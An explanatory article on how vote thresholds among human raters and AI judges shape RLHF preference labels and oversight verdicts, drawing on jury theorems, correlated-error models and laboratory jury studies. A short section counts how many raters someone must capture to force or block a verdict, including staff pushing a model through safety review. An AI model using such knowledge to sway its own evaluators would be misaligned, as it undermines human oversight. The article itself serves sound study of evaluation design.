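# Majority, supermajority or unanimity: how agreement thresholds among human evaluators affect AI reward signals and oversight verdicts

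## How a voting threshold turns several judgements into one verdict

An agreement threshold is the number of people who must agree before their separate judgements count as one verdict. Developers of AI systems need one whenever they ask several people to judge the same output. Suppose five people independently judge whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question is acceptable, and three approve while two object. The answer passes if the developer requires a majority but fails if the developer requires four approvals, even though the five judgements are the same.

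Each of the five is a rater, and together they form the panel for that answer. Companies also call raters annotators, labellers, graders or reviewers, but the problem of counting their votes is the same.

### Where the verdict goes

Much of the human judgement that AI developers pay for goes into training. A language model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce whatever was common in that text, including much that nobody wants from a chatbot. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, raters rank alternative outputs, most simply two responses to one prompt. Where several raters have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings by some rule, such as a majority vote. The developer then uses the combined rankings to train a reward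 model, a separate model that can score any response. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until it tends to produce responses that score well.

The threshold acts at the combining step. What comes out is a preference label, a record that response A beat response B. In the common kind of reward model, if the two responses have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

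$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Training on the label "A" pushes score a above score b equally hard whether the panel split 5–0 or 3–2, because the label records only the winner. If the developer instead recorded the share of votes (60% for A in the 3–2 split), training would settle at a gap of about 0.4 between the scores. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method that doesn't use a separate reward model, trains on the same labels and so loses the same information.

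In oversight, the verdict takes effect directly. A panel decides whether a model passes a test, whether a question belongs in the test, or whether a platform publishes a note or removes a post. Random errors can average out when a model trains on many thousands of labels, but not in a single oversight decision.

The EU's AI Act sets a legal threshold for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. It takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to the annotated *Article 14* at AI Act Documents.

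### The default outcome

A k-of-n rule accepts an item when at least k of its n raters approve. For a panel of five, three-of-five is majority rule, four-of-five is a supermajority, and five-of-five is unanimity. Any such rule also needs a default outcome for when fewer than k raters approve. Under the EU provision, the default is that nobody acts on the match.

The default has a large advantage. Goodin and List (2003) point out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that it can win even if no one votes for it. Under a four-of-five rule, an answer with three approvals fails although only two raters wanted it to. With n raters, requiring k approvals to accept an answer means that n − k + 1 objections are enough to reject it. A unanimity rule is therefore very strict about acceptance but needs only one objection to reject, so a single rater who misreads the question can reject a good answer.

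We therefore learn little from the word "unanimous" until we know the question and the default. Two developers could both truthfully advertise a unanimous panel and still treat the same answer differently. Suppose four of the five raters think an answer is harmful and one thinks it is safe. A developer who removes an answer only if all five call it harmful would keep this one up, while a developer who publishes an answer only if all five call it safe would block it.

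The bias towards the default is a defect unless there is a good reason for it. Goodin and List accept that a presumption like that of innocence in criminal courts can justify the asymmetry. Where no such reason exists, they offer a symmetrical version, in which either verdict needs the same supermajority and otherwise there is no verdict. They prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and still name a winner whenever one side has more votes, which is why the symmetrical version sometimes leaves a case undecided. Simple majority rule avoids this by giving up the minority veto.

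The symmetrical version suits preference labels fairly well because neither of the two responses is a status quo. If too few raters agree, the developer can discard the pair or send it to adjudication, where the raters discuss it or another rater decides.

### Condorcet's theorem, and what "correct" means

The mathematical case for asking several raters goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Its assumptions, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists them, are that voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, that they judge independently, and that each picks exactly one of two options. If each of n voters is right with probability p, and n is odd, then the chance that the majority is right is

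$$\sum_{h>n/2}\binom{n}{h}p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}$$

The sum covers every number h of correct votes that makes a majority. When p is above one half, the total rises toward 1 as n grows. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, a panel of five 94.2%, and a panel of seven 96.7%.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that shows why adding raters can make a majority verdict more accurate. Two raters added to a panel of three can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote. If each rater is right 80% of the time, there is a 6.1% chance that the original majority is wrong by one vote and both new raters are right, which corrects the verdict. There is a 1.5% chance that the majority is right by one vote and both new raters are wrong, which spoils it. The difference, 4.6 percentage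 points, is the gain in accuracy from three raters to five.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Raters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and working conditions make their votes correlated. The figures in the rest of this section assume independent errors, so they are a best case.

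The theorem also requires that the question being voted on have a correct answer. Whether a response gives the correct dose of a drug is a matter of fact. Which of two poems is better may not be, and *Jury Theorems* allows that judgements of taste might merely express desires. The entry adds that the correct answer can be a social fact rather than an eternal truth, as long as that fact exists before the vote and does not depend on it.

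Which social fact, though? Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play, and each gives "correct" a different sense:

- Raters may stand in for the designers. The correct label is then the one the designers would have chosen, and disagreement is noise. OpenAI's team took this line with InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF: they wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened raters partly by agreement with the researchers.
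- Raters may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. For a fact, Condorcet's reasoning applies. For community opinion the target is itself a distribution. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, "60%" is the correct answer and the label "offensive" is a distortion of it.
- Raters may have authority, as a representative sample of the public entitled to settle the matter. There is then no independent standard to get wrong, and the choice of threshold becomes a question about fairness.

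Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT instructions asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs, which leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, personal conviction or community standards. A split vote from such a panel is hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that with three raters per post it cannot distinguish a real difference in values from one rater's misreading. It also offers the untested hypothesis that averaging such judgements in reward models presents a value judgement as a fact.

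So the accuracy figures that follow apply only where an item is good or bad by a standard fixed in advance. It makes no sense to speak of a panel's "error rate" when the raters are exercising authority.

### Five independent raters

If each rater on the panel of five is right 80% of the time on good and bad answers alike, a good answer wins any given rater's approval with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The panel can approve a bad answer (a false acceptance) or fail to approve a good one (a false rejection). Both rates come from the binomial sum above, starting at k approvals instead of a bare majority.

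| Approvals required | False acceptance (share of bad items) | False rejection (share of good items) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring four of five votes instead of a majority cuts false acceptances by a factor of almost nine but rejects a quarter of the good answers. Requiring unanimity cuts false acceptances by a further factor of 21 but rejects two thirds of the good answers. That last step prevents well under one mistake per hundred bad answers and adds 41 mistakes per hundred good ones.

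The symmetrical rule discussed earlier, under which either verdict needs four votes, falls between these. The panel reaches the right verdict on 73.7% of items and the wrong one on 0.7%, and leaves 25.6% undecided. Whether that beats majority rule depends on how much harm an undecided item does. A developer with plenty of preference pairs to spare may lose very little.

### Costs, bad items and the best threshold

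Nothing in the table says which row to choose. For that we need to know how common bad items are and how much each kind of mistake matters. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked this out for organisations that accept or reject investment projects, and their model carries over directly. They combine the two considerations into one number, β:

$$\beta=\frac{\text{share of bad items}\times\text{cost of accepting a bad one}}{\text{share of good items}\times\text{cost of rejecting a good one}}$$

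When β is 1 the two kinds of risk balance. A large β means that bad items are common, or harmful, or both.

The panel's votes have to outweigh β. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows that, under Condorcet's assumptions, their weight depends only on the margin, which is approvals minus objections. With raters who are 80% accurate, each approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by four, and each objection divides them by four. A 3–2 approval multiplies the odds by four, the same as one rater's approval. A 4–1 approval multiplies them by 64, the same as a 3–0 approval from a smaller panel, and a 5–0 approval multiplies them by 1,024.

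These numbers fix the best threshold. Accepting an item on a 3–2 vote is worthwhile only if β is below 4, and on a 4–1 vote only if β is below 64. Majority rule is thus best for β between ¼ and 4, four-of-five for β between 4 and 64, and unanimity above 64. (Beyond 1,024 even unanimous approval is too weak, and the developer should reject everything or find better raters.)

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are bad, and accepting a bad one does ten times the harm of rejecting a good one (β = 10). If a false rejection counts as one unit of harm, majority rule results in about 319 units, four-of-five about 165, and unanimity about 338. In this case, a developer who requires unanimity because bad answers are dangerous does slightly worse than one who requires only a bare majority.

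The best threshold depends on how common bad answers are as well as on the stakes. If accepting a bad answer is a hundred times worse than rejecting a good one, but only one answer in a hundred is bad, β is about 1 and majority rule is best. If nine answers in ten are bad, β is 9 even when the two mistakes are equally bad, and an answer approved 3–2 has only a 31% chance of being good. *Are qualified majority rules special?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different formal argument, in which the best supermajority depends on the prior bias towards the status quo, the ability of the voters and the size of the body.

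The raters' ability can matter as much as the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz find that when raters are equally likely to make either kind of error, the best threshold moves towards majority rule as the raters become more accurate. At 90% accuracy, for example, a 3–2 approval multiplies the odds by nine, so majority rule remains best up to a β of 9.

Errors are often lopsided, however, and the case for unanimity is strongest when raters miss flaws far more often than they object to good work. Suppose raters checking proofs for mistakes each approve 98% of sound proofs and 50% of flawed ones. Majority rule accepts half of the flawed proofs, while unanimity accepts about 3% of them and rejects fewer than 10% of the sound ones. One objection now carries more information than several approvals, so letting it decide is sensible even when β is 1. Before choosing unanimity, a developer would want to know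 how often a lone objector is right.

Thresholds also have to change with the size of the panel. Sah and Stiglitz show that k should rise as n grows, but by less than n does (about half as much when the two error rates are equal). Unanimity breaks this rule because it raises k as fast as n. With ten raters at 80% accuracy, a good answer passes unanimously only 11% of the time, against 33% with five. Keeping k fixed while the panel grows makes wrong approvals more likely. The EU provision requires at least two confirmations but doesn't specify how many people to ask. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, two checkers will both confirm a false match 4% of the time, but an operator who asked five people and acted on any two confirmations would accept it 26% of the time.

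A percentage threshold does not set a consistent standard of proof either. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the strength of a verdict depends on the margin of votes, and a two-thirds rule requires a margin of one on a panel of three but ten on a panel of thirty. List compares a 12–0 verdict with one of 507–493, and under these assumptions the second is stronger because its margin is 14 rather than 12. But if a thousand raters really were independent and 80% accurate, a 507–493 vote would almost never occur, so anyone who saw one should doubt the assumptions before trusting the verdict. List also shows that the margin is not all that matters when raters are better at recognising one kind of item than the other.

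Unanimity can require fewer readings, a practical advantage that error rates don't capture. A developer can send an item to one rater at a time and stop at the first objection, an arrangement Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy. With five raters, this gives the same verdicts as a five-person unanimity rule, but in the 80% example a bad item needs only 1.25 readings on average and a good one 3.4, instead of five.

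### How many raters an outsider must control

The analysis so far assumes that raters vote honestly, but someone with an interest in the verdict might bribe raters, recruit them or pose as several of them. Under a k-of-n rule, whoever controls k raters can force acceptance, and whoever controls n − k + 1 can block it. On a panel of five, majority rule requires three raters to force acceptance and three to block it. A four-of-five rule requires four to force and two to block, and unanimity requires five and one. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so on a panel of a given size, any threshold change that makes acceptance harder to force also makes it easier to block, and only a larger panel can make both harder.

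Most manipulators don't need full control of a panel to influence its verdicts. If one rater on the five-person panel always approves and the other four are honest and 80% accurate, majority rule accepts 18% of bad answers, up from 5.8% with five honest raters. Four-of-five accepts 2.7% and unanimity 0.16%. If the planted rater always objects instead, majority rule rejects 18% of good answers, four-of-five rejects 59%, and unanimity rejects all of them. A developer who expects its own staff to push a model through a safety review therefore has reason to set a high threshold, while one who expects a rival to obstruct good answers has reason to set a low one.

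The count is a reason to have large panels even when extra raters add no information. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) argue in *A Capture Theory of Committees* that committees may exist partly to make outside influence more expensive, and that the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake in its decision. Honest raters can also distort a verdict if they vote against their own judgement because of how they expect the rule to treat their vote.

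## What happens to every threshold when raters make the same mistakes

The error rates given so far assume that raters make mistakes independently of one another, which is rarely true of real panels. If raters tend to be wrong about the same items, extra votes add less information than they appear to, and strict thresholds lose most of the protection developers choose them for.

### Why raters err together

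Raters' shared circumstances usually make their errors positively correlated, and *Jury Theorems* gives a simple reason. If one rater gets an item wrong, that is some evidence that the circumstances favour wrong answers, so the other raters are probably wrong too. The same reasoning applies to right answers.

People who judge AI outputs can make the same mistake for several reasons. If every rater is instructed to prefer thorough answers, they will all overrate a long answer that is wrong. Raters trained on the same worked examples will overlook whatever the examples left out. Features of the answer itself, such as flattery or a confident tone, may also win most people over. And if the panel can't see the document that a chatbot is summarising, none of its members can catch an invented quotation.

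*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) addresses the last cause, missing information. In its example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror sees the hair but none knows about the wind. The jurors in the model interpret this shared evidence independently. As the jury grows, its majority settles on what an ideal observer would conclude from that evidence, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case in ten, a jury of ten thousand is wrong in about one case in ten. Dietrich and List also prove that even a unanimous verdict from an arbitrarily large jury can leave reasonable doubt. A developer whose raters lack information should show them more, such as the source document or a test run of the code, because neither adding raters nor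 raising the threshold can supply the missing information.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on nine items in ten, but only 35% of the time on the tenth, which contains a trap. Each rater is then right 80% of the time overall, as in the earlier examples. A majority of five is wrong on 10% of items, and so is a majority of five thousand, which gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the traps wrong. On the traps, adding raters raises the error rate, from 65% for a single rater to 76% for a majority of five. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a tension between independence and competence. We can make the errors independent by grouping items that are alike in every relevant way and looking at each group separately, but raters will then do worse than a coin toss on some of the groups.

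Training averages out random errors but not shared ones. A fault that most raters reward appears repeatedly in the labels, and the reward model learns to reward it too. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, discussed later, is an example.

### How many votes a panel is worth

We can put a number on the loss. Count each wrong vote as 1 and each right vote as 0, and let v be the variance of a single vote. If n raters vote independently, the share of wrong votes on the panel has variance v/n. If every pair of raters has error correlation r, each pair moves together to some extent, and the variance is larger:

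$$\frac{v}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

A panel of m independent raters would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five raters with a correlation (r) of 0.25 therefore count as 5/2, or 2.5, independent votes. Ten such raters count as about 3.1, so doubling the rating bill adds about half a vote. However many raters the developer hires, the total never exceeds 1/r, or 4.

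To estimate r, a developer needs items with known answers. Suppose two raters are each wrong on 20% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 8%, the correlation is the excess divided by the variance of one vote: (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25. r is worth estimating separately for good and bad items, for a reason explained below.

### The panel of five again

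In this example, the five raters from the previous section share a single judgement on a random quarter of items and judge the rest independently. Both the shared and the independent judgements are right 80% of the time. The errors of any two raters then have a correlation of 0.25.

A unanimity rule can accept a bad answer in two ways. The raters may share a single judgment that is wrong, which happens on 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of bad answers, or they may judge independently and all make the same mistake, which adds 0.02%. The same method gives the error rates for the other thresholds.

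| Approvals required | False acceptance, independent | False acceptance, correlated | False rejection, independent | False rejection, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 55% | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 25% | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 5.5% | 26% | 25% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 5.0% | 67% | 55% |

When raters share mistakes, majority rule gets noticeably worse, but unanimity loses far more of its protection against bad answers, accepting over 150 times as many as when raters err independently. Requiring unanimity instead of four-of-five agreement excludes another 0.5% of bad answers but also another 31% of good ones. The same weakness affects any rule that lets one objection remove an item, such as the one the SWE-bench Verified reviewers used for coding tasks, because nobody objects when all the raters share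 a blind spot.

Unanimity does improve in one way. It rejects 55% of good answers instead of 67%, because raters whose votes are correlated more often approve good answers together. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that the acceptance rate averaged over all n possible thresholds always equals the approval rate of a single rater. Each false-acceptance column in the table therefore averages 20%. Correlation doesn't change that average, but it shifts false acceptances from the lenient rules to the strict ones.

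With independent raters, a 5–0 approval multiplied the odds that an answer is good by 1,024, and a 4–1 approval multiplied them by 64. With the correlated panel, a 5–0 approval multiplies them by only 8.9 but a 4–1 approval still multiplies them by 64, so the split vote is stronger evidence that the answer is good. The lone objection shows that the raters were not voting as one on this answer, so the four approvals are separate judgements. If half of all answers are bad, one in ten of those approved 5–0 is bad, compared with about one in 65 of those approved 4–1.

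This affects the choice of threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, half of them bad, with β = 10, four-of-five was the best rule and resulted in 165 units of harm. It is still the best rule with the correlated panel, but the harm rises to 399 units. Majority rule results in 514 units and unanimity in 528, both more than the 500 units from rejecting every answer unread. Unanimity is not the best choice for this panel at any β, because four-of-five results in less harm until β reaches 64, and rejecting everything results in less harm than either rule from a β of about 14.

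### Jury theorems for dependent votes

Theorists noticed the problem with Condorcet's independence assumption decades ago. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced two models of dependence, meant for both juries and machines that run as long as most of their parts do. Later work on juries took up a model with an opinion leader who doesn't vote. Each voter copies the leader's opinion with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* expresses this dependence as the correlation between any two votes, which is π² if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters. A correlation of 0.25 therefore means that each voter copies the leader half the time.

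*Bridging Dependence* also reports that Spiekermann and Goodin found a level of influence at which large majorities stop being reliable. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader, with probability 1 − π, and then judging correctly, with probability p. If the combined probability, (1 − π)p, is above one half, a large enough panel will outvote the leader's mistake. If it is below one half, the majority will repeat the mistake, and more voters make this more certain. For voters who are 80% accurate, the limit is π = 0.375, which is a correlation of only 0.14. Beyond that limit, a very large panel is no more accurate than its leader alone.

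Ladha showed in 1992 that majority votes in large groups still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters is small enough, as Pivato (2017) recounts in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. Pivato extends this to a wide class of voting rules, provided the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. That can happen when each voter is connected to only a few others. For example, if raters work in hundreds of small teams and only teammates influence one another, most pairs of raters are unconnected, and the average covariance falls as teams are added.

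A common guideline connects every rater to every other, so adding raters does not lower the average correlation. Pivato's theorem is little help in that case, and a theorem about very large groups guarantees little for a panel of five anyway. Two other results in Pivato's survey seem more useful to a developer. Owen argued in 1986 that when voters fall into groups whose members err together, taking a majority within each group and then a majority of the groups can be more reliable than one direct vote. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2011) found that, for one special family of correlated votes, a certain threshold cancels the effect of the correlation altogether.

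### Li and Hai's one-factor model

The example in which raters vote as one is simple but crude, since it has them share either everything or nothing. Li and Hai use a more gradual model, which they combine with the Sah–Stiglitz analysis of costs. Each rater forms a hidden score for an item and approves if the score falls below a cutoff. The score of rater i is

$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

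Here W is a component that all the raters share on that item, and ε is the rater's own deviation. Both are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. W might represent how suspicious the item looks to everybody, and ε one person's mood or expertise. The correlation between hidden scores, ρ, is larger than the correlation between votes. For raters who are 80% accurate, a ρ of about 0.44 produces the vote correlation of 0.25 used above.

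A bigger panel averages out the ε terms but can do nothing about W. Li and Hai show that, as the panel grows, the error rate of a majority falls only to

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where p is the accuracy of one rater and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.44 the limit is about 10%, half the error rate of a single rater. A different threshold doesn't remove the problem. Li and Hai prove that every rule that looks only at the votes, however clever, has a floor below which its expected loss cannot fall.

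As the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) rises, a unanimity rule accepts more bad items, and a rule that accepts on a single approval rejects more good ones. As ρ approaches 1, every threshold gives the same result as asking one rater.

The damage a given correlation does depends on its pattern. The table below applies the opinion-leader model and the one-factor model to the same five raters. In all three correlated rows, the raters are 80% accurate, the vote correlation is 0.25 and the effective number of votes is 2.5.

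| Pattern of errors | Majority of five wrong | Unanimity accepts a bad item | Unanimity rejects a good item | Very large majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | 0.03% | 67% | 0% |
| All vote as one on a quarter of items | 9.3% | 5.0% | 55% | 5% |
| Each copies a leader half the time | 14% | 1.6% | 53% | 20% |
| One common factor | 14% | 1.8% | 51% | 10% |

The best threshold depends on which pattern the errors follow. Under the one-factor model, a 5–0 approval multiplies the odds by about 28 and a 4–1 approval by about 5.6, so unanimity is the best rule for any β between those two numbers. At β = 10, a developer should therefore choose unanimity if the errors follow the one-factor pattern and four-of-five if the raters sometimes vote as a single rater. The effective number of votes is a useful warning that a panel may be worth fewer votes than it has members, but choosing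 a threshold requires knowing how often the whole panel is wrong at once.

In the one-factor model, a unanimous yes is always the strongest vote if the correlation ρ is the same for good and bad items. This changes when raters' errors are more correlated on bad items. Li and Hai give an example with nine raters who each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, where a 9–0 approval can be weaker evidence of quality than an 8–1 approval. Errors on good items are more independent, so even a good item will often draw an objection or two. On bad items the raters tend to make the same mistake, so when they wrongly approve one, they tend to do so unanimously. For very large panels, the best rule may accept an item only if the share of approvals falls within a band and reject it if approval is overwhelming, which no k-of-n rule can do.

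It seems plausible that human raters have this kind of lopsided correlation. Most bad answers are obviously bad, but a fluent answer with a hidden error could fool every rater at once, while raters probably object to good answers for more varied reasons. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by measuring the correlation separately on good and bad items.

### Measurements on panels of AI models

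Li and Hai tested their theory by giving 28 language models four tasks with known answers: checking claims against evidence, checking worked solutions to maths problems (half with a planted arithmetic error), reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Each model judged each of the 1,557 items four times, once at the least random output setting and three times with more randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

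Taking the majority of three runs of the same model was hardly better than using one run, and the median correlation between hidden scores was 1.00. Models from different families did better, but among the openly available ones the correlation still averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages exclude models that approved or rejected almost everything, because their correlations can't be estimated. For judges with 80% accuracy, correlations in the range Li and Hai measured would leave 21% to 90% of a single judge's error in place, however large the panel.

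They then compared three ways of choosing a threshold. They estimated each model's accuracy and the correlations on half the items and measured the resulting losses on the other half. The loss is the share of good items rejected plus β times the share of bad items accepted, multiplied by 100. They varied β from ¼ to 4.

| How the threshold is chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
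| From costs and accuracy, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From costs, accuracy and correlation | 50.77 |

Accounting for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases and produced 18% of the total improvement. The other 82% came from taking costs and accuracy into account. A developer who uses majority rule out of habit should probably start with costs and accuracy, then refine the threshold by accounting for correlation. The gain from that refinement is distinguishable from zero (the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 2.33 units), and including correlation also made the predicted losses much more accurate. But Li and Hai measured the gain on items from the same four benchmarks they used for the estimates, and a panel may share different errors on new kinds of items.

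*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is equivalent to. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five of them.

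The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges chose the same label for 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, as the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help either, and raised the correlation to 0.46.

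Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of sentences and found 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. On a fourth set, the judges had to pick the better of two AI responses, as raters do when they produce preference labels. The nine judges had 1.99 effective votes on this set, and the best single judge (95.5% right) beat the majority (92.7%). More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little, and the best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

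Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these errors may not really be errors, but ambiguity can't explain most of the result. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where the human annotators disagreed most. Across all 51, an average of 35% of the annotators chose the same answer as the judges. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed with one another, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes.

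### Do people err together as much?

All of these measurements are of AI models, and we can't assume the numbers hold for people. Language models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, and we have no reason to expect human raters to share mistakes to the same degree.

For comparison, Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 that annotators had given. These panels counted as 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three sets of sentences, roughly twice as many as the nine AI judges. By the formula above, that corresponds to error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16.

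There are two reasons to think that this makes people look more independent than they are. First, the annotators' own majority decided which label was correct, so whenever most of them shared a mistake, Kohli's method counted it as the right answer. The human figures therefore leave out the mistakes that do the most damage to a panel. The AI judges did not have this advantage, because their own majority did not decide the correct label. Second, the simulated panels are random draws from a large crowd, whereas a developer's five raters may have had the same training and follow the same detailed guideline, so their errors could well be more correlated.

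Even the lowest of these correlations would weaken a strict rule. If the five raters from the earlier example voted as one on only 8% of items, unanimity would accept 1.6% of bad answers. That is a third of the rate at a correlation of 0.25, but about 50 times the rate for independent raters.

People are also poor at allowing for correlation when they read a verdict. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. A unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or wrong, so the recipient can't correct the mistake from the verdict alone.

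Sasahara and colleagues suggest using past votes to check for shared mistakes, by comparing how often the panel splits with how often an independent panel would. Five independent raters with 80% accuracy should be unanimous on about 33% of items. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure is about 50%, both in the model where raters sometimes all cast the same vote and in the one-factor model. A panel may also agree more often than expected because some items are easy for everyone or some raters are much better than others. To distinguish these causes from shared mistakes, a developer would still have to slip in some items with known answers, preferably including bad ones that look good.

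## Laboratory juries: majority and unanimity compared

A unanimous verdict can be weaker evidence than it looks because evaluators may share the same mistakes, or because they may vote differently when they know the rule is unanimity. Economists analyzed the second problem for criminal juries and then tested it in the laboratory. Convicting the defendant corresponds to accepting an item, and acquittal is the default. The jurors in these models all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but they can still have a reason to vote against what their own evidence suggests.

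### When a vote matters

A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other votes leave the result open. Under majority rule, that happens when the others are evenly split, which gives the juror no reason to doubt their own impression. Under unanimity, where one objection blocks a conviction, it happens only when everyone else has voted to convict. A juror with doubts can therefore assume that all the others voted guilty, since the juror's own vote makes no difference otherwise. But if the others voted based on what each of them noticed, their votes are strong evidence that the defendant is guilty.

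In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks used this kind of reasoning to challenge an unstated assumption in most proofs of Condorcet's theorem, that people who all want the right answer will each vote for the answer they think is right. They found that honest voting is not a Nash equilibrium in their model, meaning that when everyone votes honestly, at least one person could do better by changing only their own vote.

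Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied the argument to unanimity in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen describes a juror who believes the defendant is innocent but votes guilty, in effect leaving the decision to the better-informed group. But the other jurors may be doing the same.

### Three jurors and six

Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each juror receives a private signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which is right 70% of the time. In a jury of three that must be unanimous to convict, if the others vote honestly, the vote of a juror with an innocent signal is decisive only when the other two have guilty signals. One of these cancels the juror's own signal and the other remains, so the defendant is guilty with probability 70%, and the juror should vote guilty.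 In a jury of six, four guilty signals remain, and the probability is 97%.

If every juror always voted guilty, however, the votes would carry no information, and each juror should go back to following their own signal. The equilibrium lies in between. Let σ be the probability that a juror with an innocent signal votes guilty, while jurors with guilty signals always do. A juror then votes guilty with probability 0.7 + 0.3σ if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 + 0.7σ if not. For a juror with an innocent signal to be indifferent between the two votes, the guilty votes of the n − 1 others must exactly offset that signal:

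$$\left(\frac{0.7+0.3\sigma}{0.3+0.7\sigma}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

The solution is σ = 0.31 for three jurors and 0.65 for six. The table compares this equilibrium with honest voting and with majority rule, which requires two of three votes, or four of six, to convict. Under these majority rules, honest voting is an equilibrium.

| Jury | Rule and behaviour | Convicts an innocent defendant | Acquits a guilty defendant |
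|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Unanimity, honest | 2.7% | 66% |
| Three | Unanimity, strategic | 14% | 50% |
| Three | Majority | 22% | 22% |
| Six | Unanimity, honest | 0.07% | 88% |
| Six | Unanimity, strategic | 19% | 48% |
| Six | Majority | 7.0% | 26% |

With three jurors, unanimity protects the innocent better than majority rule does, though far less than it appears to. With six, strategic voting makes wrongful convictions under unanimity about 250 times as common, and unanimity leads to more of them than majority rule does. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous convicts 21% of innocent defendants, and this figure approaches 23% as the jury grows, while nearly half of guilty defendants still go free. Under majority rule, both errors shrink towards zero as jurors are added.

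In the jury of six, strategic voting cuts the overall error rate under unanimity from 44% to 34%, because it prevents so many wrongful acquittals. The jurors are compensating for a rule that is too strict for people who consider wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. They can't compensate fully, and the error rate under majority rule is much lower, at 16%.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad. In the jury of six, a decisive juror with an innocent signal faces odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of guilt if the others vote honestly. If jurors consider a wrongful conviction 50 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, those odds are too low to convict, and honest voting is an equilibrium. Many people think convicting the innocent is worse, but for honest voting to be an equilibrium in a jury of twelve,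 jurors would have to consider it about 4,800 times as bad.

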